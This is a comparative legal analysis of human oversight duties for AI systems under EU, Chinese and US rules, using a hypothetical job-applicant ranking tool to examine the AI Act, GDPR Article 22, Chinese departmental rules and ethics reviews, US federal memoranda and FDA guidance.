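# What human oversight requirements in Chinese, EU and US AI rules actually demand

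## The rules compared and which of them bind

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let a person watch, question, correct or stop an AI system. Lawmakers and officials in China, the European Union and the United States have all required it for some uses of AI. Their texts range from statutes with fines in the millions to policy papers that do not legally bind companies. The wording is similar across these texts, but the duties often have little in common.

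A large company might use software to score and rank 200 applicants for a job. The hiring manager looks at the top ten and clicks "approve", and the other 190 receive a rejection email. A human took part in this process, but whether anyone exercised oversight depends on which duty is in question.

The company that wrote the software may have to build it so that a person can see why an applicant scored low and can change the result. The employer may have to choose a reviewer with the training, authority and time to disagree with the list. The applicant in 140th place may have a right to have a person look at her case again. A legislature could also require that a person make the decision, so that a rejection by the software alone has no effect. And somebody has to be able to switch the software off if it starts giving everyone over fifty a score of zero.

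The manager's click doesn't resolve these questions. An employer can buy software with an excellent override button and then give the manager only four minutes to review the whole list. It can also offer a generous appeals process for decisions made with software that none of its staff understand. Knowing that the law requires human oversight is therefore of little use without knowing who owes which duties to whom.

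A person overrides the system when they replace or disregard its output in a particular case, as when the manager moves applicant 140 into the interview pile. A stop function is a control or procedure that halts a running system in a safe state. In EU terms, the software company is the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An example is a manager who would have shortlisted applicant 140 on the CV alone but lets the low score stand.

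The rules also differ in whether they are binding. A rule is binding if an authority or a court can impose a consequence for breaching it. Soft law covers guidance, policy opinions, voluntary frameworks and standards that carry no penalty of their own. Some American texts fit neither description well because they bind government officials as orders from their superiors but do not bind private companies.

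The table gives the main instruments. Its penalty column shows the maximum fine where there is one.

| Instrument | Issuer and date | Addressee | Legal force | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744 | Parliament and Council, 2024; amended July 2026 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Binding in all member states | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | High-risk duties start 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
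| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Parliament and Council, 2016 | Organisations that control personal data | Binding in all member states | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Applies since May 2018 |
| **China:** Personal Information Protection Law | National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2021 | Anyone who handles personal information | Statute | RMB 50 million or 5% of annual turnover | In force since November 2021 |
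| Algorithm recommendation provisions | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other bodies, 2021 | Online services that use recommendation algorithms | Departmental rule | RMB 100,000 | In force since 1 March 2022 |
| Generative AI measures | CAC and six other bodies, 2023 | Generative AI services open to the public | Departmental rule | Warnings and suspension; fines through other laws | In force since 15 August 2023 |
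| AI ethics review measures (trial) | Ten bodies, March 2026 | Universities, research and medical institutions, companies | Required procedure, in a lower-ranking document | Only through other laws | In force since spring 2026 |
| Measures on human-like AI services | CAC and four other bodies, 10 April 2026 | Providers of AI companions and similar services; app stores | Departmental rule | RMB 200,000 | In force since 15 July 2026 |
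| Implementation Opinions on agents | CAC and two other bodies, 8 May 2026 | Government bodies and industry | Soft law | None | Issued, with no start date |
| General AI law | None yet | None yet | None | None | On the State Council's 2026 work plan |
| **US:** Memorandum M-25-21 | Office of Management and Budget, April 2025 | Federal agencies | Binds agencies only | No fine; the agency must stop the use | Minimum practices due since April 2026 |
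| Directive 3000.09 | Department of Defense, reissued January 2023 | Armed forces and defence offices | Internal policy | No fine | Applies since January 2023 |
| Colorado AI Act | State legislature, May 2024 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | State statute | $20,000 per violation | 2025 amendment set the start at 30 June 2026, to allow time for a rewrite |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025 | Businesses under the state privacy act | State regulation | Fines per violation | Automated-decision duties start 1 January 2027 |
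| California employment rules on automated decisions | California Civil Rights Council, 2025 | Employers | State regulation | Remedies for discrimination | In force since October 2025 |

### European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what providers must build into high-risk systems. It is probably the best-known oversight clause anywhere, but it does not apply yet. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, or if it is a safety-relevant part of a product, such as a medical device, regulated under the laws in Annex I.

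The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The legislators' stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest.

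For the hiring manager, the transitional rule may matter more than the new date. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, this depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A provider that lawfully sold one copy before 2 December 2027 can therefore keep selling the unchanged design with no new obligations. An employer could thus buy a ranking tool in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. It is hard to guess how often this will happen, since commercial AI software rarely goes two years without changes and a significant redesign ends the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design is unchanged.

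The same amendment narrows the oversight duty for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt acts specifying where companies may set aside parts of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, because older product law already gives equal protection. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028.

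Some duties already bind the manager's employer. One is Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025 to every provider and deployer, whether or not their AI systems are high-risk. It originally required them to ensure that staff who operate AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they need only take measures that support the development of that literacy, and they do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An employer could therefore comply by providing a training course, even if the manager ignores what it teaches.

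The GDPR matters more than the AI Act here. Its Article 22, enforceable since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The maximum fine is also higher than the one the AI Act sets for high-risk duties. A rejected applicant who wants a human to look at her file in December 2026 has to rely on data protection law. It is hard to determine whether the manager's click takes the case outside Article 22.

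### China

China regulates AI through instruments of different rank rather than a single AI law, and an instrument's rank largely determines the consequences of breaking it. Statutes of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations. Departmental rules, which ministries publish by numbered order, come next. The opinions, notices and trial measures that Chinese lawyers call normative documents rank below them.

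The Administrative Penalty Law bars normative documents from creating penalties. Departmental rules may create fines where no higher law covers the matter, but in 2021 the State Council capped those fines at RMB 100,000 (about $15,000), or RMB 200,000 where a breach harms financial security or people's lives or health.

The measures on human-like AI services, which cover AI that imitates a person's character and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, illustrate the cap on fines. Five bodies issued them as Order No. 21, according to the heading of the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for serious cases or a refusal to correct the breach, rising to RMB 200,000 where the breach endangers life and health and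 does harm. Both maximums match the State Council's ceilings exactly. The gap between these fines and the AI Act's €15 million therefore reflects the measures' legal rank more than how seriously Chinese regulators take companion chatbots. Fines also matter less than the authorities' other powers. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a running guide to the field, lists suspension of services or business licences, blocking and blacklisting among them.

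The Personal Information Protection Law is a statute, so the cap does not apply to it, and its maximum fine is 250 times higher. It is also the Chinese instrument that most plainly covers the hiring manager. Most of the others regulate what companies offer to the public. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that the generative AI measures do not apply to a company that only develops a system or uses it in-house. The algorithm provisions apply to internet information services. The human-like measures expressly exclude work assistants, customer service tools and question-and-answer tools. On a plain reading, a ranking program used only within the personnel department falls outside all three.

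The ethics review measures reach further into organisations, requiring universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do AI research and development to have projects with ethical risks reviewed. Outside experts must carry out a second review of three kinds of project, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. 解 and colleagues note that an organisation can skip the second review if it has already registered its system under the older algorithm or generative AI rules and that process included an ethics review.

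Lawyers disagree about the date of these measures. Latham & Watkins says they were jointly issued on 20 March 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 April for both publication and entry into force, and DLA Piper gives 3 April. The ministries probably signed the text in March and released it in April. By December, the difference has no practical effect.

The Implementation Opinions on agents have caused more serious confusion. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions for a user, such as sending messages or making payments. The CAC issued the Opinions on 8 May 2026 with China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry. Under the Opinions, users should keep the final say over what an agent does, and decisions fall into three categories according to how much an agent may do alone. Nair reported in *China activates world's first national AI agent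 governance framework* that the Opinions became a binding regulation on 15 July 2026, together with the human-like measures.

That is a mistake. The 15 July date applies only to the human-like measures. On the day the Opinions were released, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, described them as guidelines and gave no effective date. A CAC official quoted in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) called them "a concrete measure for carrying out" the State Council's "AI+" policy, a programme to spread AI through the economy.

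The two texts also differ in the basis they cite. Order No. 21 opens by citing the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, while the Opinions, in the bilingual copy from Sinocism, cite only the policy programme. The Opinions' provisions on safety and governance, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, contain no fine, and a document of this rank could not have created a penalty. Much of the text consists of instructions to explore, study, encourage and guide.

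A company that sells agents to hospitals would still be foolish to ignore the Opinions. In sensitive sectors, under point 11, the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide where agents may operate and to apply filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". Those powers come from existing law, and the Opinions direct regulators to use them. Point 3 backs mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and such standards are binding. Further guidance, also soft law, followed in July 2026, when the national committee for cybersecurity standards advised organisations that use agents to define in advance which high-risk operations need confirmation, as DLA Piper reports.

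In 2025, delegates to the National People's Congress called for a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plan of 12 May 2026 includes an aim to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but gives no timetable or details. Until such a law takes effect, what Chinese law requires for AI depends on the service and whom it is offered to.

### United States

In the United States, which oversight rules bind a manager depends mostly on the manager's employer. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, which surveys the three jurisdictions up to early 2026, found that the country had no comprehensive federal AI statute but that nearly 40 states had pursued AI legislation in 2025.

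If the manager works for a federal agency, the main text is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises the agencies. It requires agencies to apply minimum practices, including human oversight, to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to comply, until April 2026. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum affects software companies only through what agencies ask of them as customers, and it does not apply to a supermarket chain that uses the same ranking tool.

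US defence policy is similar. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is an internal instruction that binds the military, and the department can rewrite it without approval from Congress.

For private employers, the relevant rules come from the states. California has two sets of rules that affect hiring. Its Civil Rights Council applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems from October 2025. Separate duties written by the state's privacy agency start on 1 January 2027 for businesses that let technology replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about people. Colorado's AI Act would let people appeal an adverse decision to a human reviewer where feasible. The legislature voted in August 2025 to delay the Act's start from February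 2026 to 30 June 2026 so that the next session could rework it. States also have rules for particular sectors. Since January 2025, for instance, California has barred health insurers from relying on software alone to find that care is medically unnecessary.

The federal government has been trying to override many of these state AI rules. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, President Trump criticised Colorado's law, told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the University of Turku survey. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override state AI laws by statute.

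Neither document cancels a state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, and a framework is a request. Only Congress, a federal agency using powers granted by Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law can block a state statute. For now the order is mainly a threat of litigation, though that may be enough to make a legislature hesitate.

If Congress passed something like the framework, it would not clearly pre-empt state oversight duties. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models and to hold developers liable for what third parties do with them. They would keep their powers over consumer protection and their own procurement. A state rule requiring employers to give rejected applicants a human reviewer might well survive, because it regulates the use of a system rather than the development of a model. That would depend largely on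 whether the drafters treated job applicants as consumers.

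## Duties to build and staff systems for human oversight

A person can oversee an AI system only if its developer has made it possible to inspect and change the output, and the organisation using the system has assigned someone capable of overseeing it. Under EU law, these are separate duties that usually fall on different companies. US rules mostly concern the organisation using the system. China's most detailed procedure concerns the committees that approve AI projects before development starts.

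### What the provider must build

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the July 2026 amendment left the whole article unchanged. Because the text says "can be", the provider must give its customers a system that people are able to oversee, but whether anybody does so is up to the customers. Because the overseers must be "natural persons", a second AI model that checks the first does not satisfy the article by itself.

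Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A manager approving a ranked list of 200 people in four minutes is highly foreseeable misuse, so a provider probably cannot defend itself just by pointing to a manual that told managers to read every CV.

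Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act gives the provider two ways to arrange human oversight. The provider can build a measure into the software, such as a panel showing which parts of a CV lowered the score. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read every tenth rejected application. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

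The provider has to build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible". If no reliable method exists for explaining why a large neural network gave applicant 140 a low score, the provider does not have to invent one. The Act does not define feasibility, and it is unclear whether a provider may leave out a feasible control because an instruction in the manual is cheaper. The article allows "either one or both" types of measure, which suggests that it may. On that reading, however, the words "when technically feasible" would have little effect, since building anything in would always be optional.

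In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) study the AI Act text as negotiators had agreed it by early 2024. They point out that if the provider picks the wrong oversight measures or builds them badly, the deployer's staff have less power to oversee the system. The provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have. Griesel and Matschak think this duty is easy to satisfy, because the provider does not have to investigate what its customers actually know.

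Article 14(4) is more concrete. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it have five abilities:

- (a) They can understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The manager would know, for instance, that the developer never tested the tool on applicants for night shifts, and would notice if everyone over fifty scored zero.
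- (b) They can "remain aware" of automation bias.
- (c) They can interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a percentile, a probability or a number of points, and the manager needs to know which.
- (d) They can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They can intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

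During negotiations, legislators softened the requirement that overseers understand the system. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission's 2021 proposal required full understanding, while the European Parliament asked only for sufficient understanding. The final wording, which requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", is closer to Parliament's version. That was sensible, since full understanding is hardly achievable for many of these systems. For interpreting the system's output, the Act refers to the tools and methods "available", and Griesel and Matschak are unsure whether an outdated tool would be enough. They doubt that legislators meant to allow one, but think the wording might cover an old method that still gives correct results.

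The Act requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is justified. Griesel and Matschak point out, for example, that switching off software that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could kill the patient. But the Act does not explain "appropriate" or "proportionate", so the provider of the ranking tool could argue that giving a reason for each of the 190 rejections would be disproportionate when the employer only wants a shortlist. Griesel and Matschak answer this sort of argument by noting that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so the demands should be high from the start. That seems right in general, but it does not settle whether the manager gets a reason for each rejection.

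The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation indicates that, among Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The developer of a recruitment tool therefore assesses its own compliance, and no authority has to approve its judgment of what is proportionate before the tool goes on sale.

Article 14 does not fix how many overseers a system needs or how often they must look at it. It also does not generally require a person to check an output before it takes effect. The Commission had suggested such a check in its 2020 White Paper on AI, and Griesel and Matschak regard its absence as a missed opportunity. The one exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match.

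### Whom the deployer must appoint

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as employers, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A junior recruiter who needs a director's signature to move an applicant up the list does not have the necessary authority. "Support" could well include enough time to do the job, although the article has no rule on time.

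Griesel and Matschak report that Parliament's version would have required deployers to give overseers the resources for effective supervision, but this requirement was dropped in the negotiations. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer would cite both points to defend a four-minute review.

Review time could also become a legal matter under Article 26(1), which obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the ranking tool's instructions limited each reviewer to thirty applications an hour, an employer that allowed four minutes for 200 would be in breach. However, employers buy such tools to save recruiters' time, so a provider has little commercial reason to include such a limit.

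Companies may be underestimating even the plain requirements of Article 26(2). According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart might show that the head of recruitment has the authority to overrule the software, but it doesn't show that she knows how to interpret a score of 62.

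The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers more people but demands less of their employers. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Under the weaker version in force since July 2026, employers must consider each person's existing knowledge and the context of use when they support these skills. The European Union said it dropped the stricter duty because that duty did not suit every type of company and burdened small ones most. The Commission must now publish practical examples, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

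Article 4 requires an effort, whereas Article 26(2) sets a standard that the overseer must meet. The copy of the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the July amendment did not change the wording of Article 26(2). From December 2027, an employer could therefore satisfy Article 4 by providing a course that the manager ignores, and still breach Article 26(2).

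### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14(4)(b) is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why it names this one. Parliament had earlier warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and referred to experiments on the problem, but the final preamble does not repeat this.

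The clause requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of a "possible tendency" to over-rely on the system, which is less than its prominence suggests. It does not require that the overseer avoid over-reliance. On a literal reading, the provider would have complied even if a manager knew the definition of this bias, had a warning about it on the screen, and still approved the top ten names without reading a CV.

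Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will read the clause this way, as a duty to display a notice. They argue that providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, mainly because Article 14(1) requires *effective* oversight. That requirement means nothing if nobody checks whether a warning works. They also suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that a provider has failed in its duty.

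They acknowledge a problem with this. The clause applies to providers, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Psychological research attributes the bias partly to the interface and how it presents information. Other causes include fatigue, workload, task complexity, poor training and whether the person is accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls much of the rest.

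Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. In their view, if the legislators considered automation bias important enough to name, the "necessary" competence and training of an overseer should include awareness of it. Deployers would then have to enable that awareness to the extent that they control the causes of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier call this reading possible and, in their opinion, plausible.

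Suppose applicant 140 is clearly better qualified than three people in the top ten. The manager misses this because it is Friday evening and the list is the seventh of the day. The software displayed a warning, explained its scores clearly and was easy to override. If the manager's bias counted as evidence against the provider, the provider could be fined up to €15 million because of another company's work schedule. That is hard to reconcile with Article 14(4), which concerns what the system enables people to do, and only as far as is proportionate.

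The case would be different if the software had preselected "approve" and hidden everyone ranked below tenth behind three menus. The provider would have made those design choices and could have tested their effect on users before selling the product. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument from effectiveness is convincing for the interface but much weaker for the workload.

Their argument about deployers has a firmer basis. The "necessary" competence in Article 26(2) is presumably the competence needed for the kind of oversight that Article 14 describes. An employer whose managers have never heard of automation bias has probably not given them the necessary training. It is less certain that the employer must also reduce a manager's workload, because Parliament's amendment failed and Article 26(3) leaves deployers some freedom. If "support" does not include time, nobody may be legally responsible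 for the main cause of the mistake about applicant 140.

Proving a breach would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely shows a bias, because an error can have many causes. Repeating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. Article 26(6) helps a little by normally requiring deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs record when the manager opened and approved the list, an applicant who complains quickly might be able to show that the review took four minutes.

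Often there is also no agreed right answer against which to judge the overseer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on fairness in hiring. A developer promises that its tool will select women at at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women, a ratio of 75%. By the developer's measure this is unfair, but one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer might reasonably see no problem. EU discrimination law also does not depend on the developer's threshold. If a hiring manager accepts the list, it is hard to know whether that shows automation bias or sound judgement about a small sample.

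The clause could also lead providers to encourage too much distrust of their systems. To avoid blame for automation bias, a provider might have its software warn that its results may be wrong, so that overseers change more of them. Wrongly changed decisions would then harm the employer and applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may prefer human mistakes to a shift of power to machines, though this is their inference.

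Another gap is that Article 6(3) lets providers exempt some systems from the high-risk rules. A provider may conclude that a system used for an Annex III purpose poses no significant risk, and no authority checks this conclusion in advance. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system too, and that the automation bias clause will not apply because the system is no longer high-risk. They would require providers to address that clause in their self-assessment.

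The gap is limited because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the ranking tool would have to comply. A system that checks a teacher's finished grades for inconsistencies might not have to, even though the teacher could change a correct grade because the software flagged it.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people and AI interact, so that providers would have to keep up with the findings. The strictest version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little willingness to pay for this and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists instead. Putting the reference in the standards is more practical than amending the Act again, because the standards bodies are still drafting.

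A harmonised standard could specify how developers should design a better screen, but it would do little about workload. Compliance with such a standard creates a presumption that a system meets the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which includes Article 14. The deployer's duties are in Section 3, so an employer would gain no such presumption by giving its managers more time.

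### United States

The federal government's rules for its own agencies resemble Article 26(2). According to the National Law Review's summary of memorandum M-25-21, agencies that use high-impact AI must ensure adequate human oversight by providing training and appropriate safeguards for human intervention. The memorandum applies to software companies only through their contracts, so an agency that wants an explanation panel has to ask for one.

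*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) also directs the larger agencies to plan for AI literacy among "non-practitioners", meaning staff who work with AI but are not specialists. Under the memorandum, risk management should be proportionate to the anticipated risk, much as in the EU. But the memorandum does not create rights for the public, so a person denied benefits could not sue under it over the caseworker's lack of training. It also does not cover AI in national security systems.

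These practices have survived a change of administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both the Biden and Trump memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics that produced the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. President Trump's officials replaced the Biden memorandum but kept a set of minimum practices, even as the administration campaigned against state AI laws.

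When a chief AI officer waives one of these practices, the agency must publish the waiver and a justification, according to the National Law Review. No EU official has a similar general power to exempt a provider from Article 14. But a provider can decide that one of the five abilities is disproportionate for its system, and it need not publish that decision. The public may therefore find it easier to learn about safeguards dropped by an American agency than about those left out by a European software company.

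The main US federal text for private companies is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations define who oversees their AI systems, assess whether operators are proficient with them, and document both. The framework is voluntary, but other laws can give it some legal weight. For example, Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they followed the framework and had found and fixed the violation themselves.

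The closest American counterpart to Article 14 is probably an exemption in medical device law. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. The FDA (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption in guidance of 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" instead of relying primarily on them.

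Software that meets all four conditions falls outside the FDA's device rules. The EU requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, whereas this part of US law lets a developer avoid regulation by making its software easy to review. This gives developers a strong reason to explain their software's recommendations. Frier Levitt notes that, for software to pass the review test, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

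Software that analyses a medical image, such as a scan, remains a device no matter how well it explains its findings. Time pressure can also lead the FDA to regulate a product. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it actively regulates the same software as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

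In January 2026, the FDA changed how its guidance on clinical decision support software treats time-critical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that a revision on 6 January replaced the 2022 guidance and was itself superseded by a version dated 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now says that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, but it has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

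On this point the American test is more realistic than Article 14(4)(b), because it accounts for the fact that a clinician without enough time may be unable to review a recommendation, whatever information is on the screen. In that case the developer has to meet the device rules, but the clinician gets no extra time. The test also depends on the software's intended purpose, so the FDA can decide that a product permits independent review without finding out whether doctors carry one out. The guidance is not binding, although the four conditions are part of a statute.

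### China

China has staffing duties too, but they mostly serve to keep a service under the company's control rather than to correct decisions about people such as applicant 140. Article 7 of the algorithm recommendation provisions requires companies to employ specialist staff and provide technical support in proportion to the scale of the service. Article 11 requires them to maintain mechanisms for manual intervention and to present content in line with "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches. The CAC's December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI proposed a similar duty to have content management staff suited to the product's scale, business and users.

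The ethics review measures of 2026 are closer to Article 14. Organisations that do AI research and development must set up an ethics committee, give it staff, premises and funding, and ensure that it can work independently. The committee must include experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation of the final measures.

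The project leader submits a plan to the committee, with the algorithm's mechanisms, data sources and expected uses, an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend a full review meeting. They consider, among other things, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation" of the system, whether it discriminates, and whether its logs make decisions traceable. The user control criterion is close to what Article 14 requires of providers, but a Chinese developer has to convince a committee before development starts, while most providers in the EU assess themselves before putting the finished product on the market.

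The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It may extend this period for complex cases, and the measures set no maximum extension. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must make a new decision within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. Projects with no more than everyday risks can go through a simplified review by two committee members. If either has doubts or the two disagree, the project goes to a full review.

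For projects that need a second review, such as highly autonomous decision systems, provincial authorities or national ministries organise a panel of outside experts, which gives its opinion within 30 days of the application. The developer's own committee, or the service centre the developer hired, then makes the formal final decision on the basis of that opinion, even for the riskiest projects. To guard against conflicts of interest, a service centre may not carry out both reviews of the same project.

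In an emergency, such as an epidemic, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if the project also needs the second review. The measures set no separate emergency deadline for the outside experts, so it is unclear how quickly such a project could begin.

After approving a project, the committee must generally review it again within 12 months, or within six months if it is on the list for outside review, and can suspend or terminate the project if the risks change. EU law has no comparable committee with continuing power over a project. But the measures regulate research and development, and they do not require an employer that only buys the finished ranking tool to train the manager who uses it. A follow-up review every 12 months also would not enable anyone to notice the same day if the tool started giving every applicant over fifty a score of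 zero.

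## Automated decisions about people and the right to human review

Laws on automated decisions focus on the person affected. An applicant ranked by software gains little from a well-trained overseer if she cannot find out the reason for her ranking and has nobody to complain to. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or largely by itself, though the exact definition varies by law. Lawmakers have had to settle how much a human must contribute before a decision stops counting as automated, and what the affected person can demand afterwards.

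Several of these laws grant rights only against automated decisions. If a decision no longer counts as automated once an employee has glanced at it, even generous rights of appeal will help very few people.

### How much human involvement is enough

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody has objected to the decision.

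Whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision depends largely on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of that word, which would let a company avoid the article by having a manager click once to approve each decision. They expect oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar line in April 2023, when it had to decide whether Uber's reviewers were involved enough to take its decisions outside the article.

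Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. It argued that software never did this alone, because a specialist risk team investigated each case and two members had to agree before a driver lost access. The district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal judges held that Article 22 applied because, on the evidence Uber had given them, the human contribution was "not much more than a purely symbolic act". In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how automated decisions used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

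The Uber ruling is useful mainly because it implies that a company that wants credit for its reviewers has to be able to describe what they do, and that adding another reviewer doesn't help if neither does much. The company has to provide this evidence because the people affected can't. Uber knew what its risk team read and how long the team spent on a case, but the drivers had no way of knowing.

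The SCHUFA case raised a different problem, because the human worked for another company. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A rejected loan applicant asked the agency how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

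The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a calculation it had never seen, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no obligations under Article 22.

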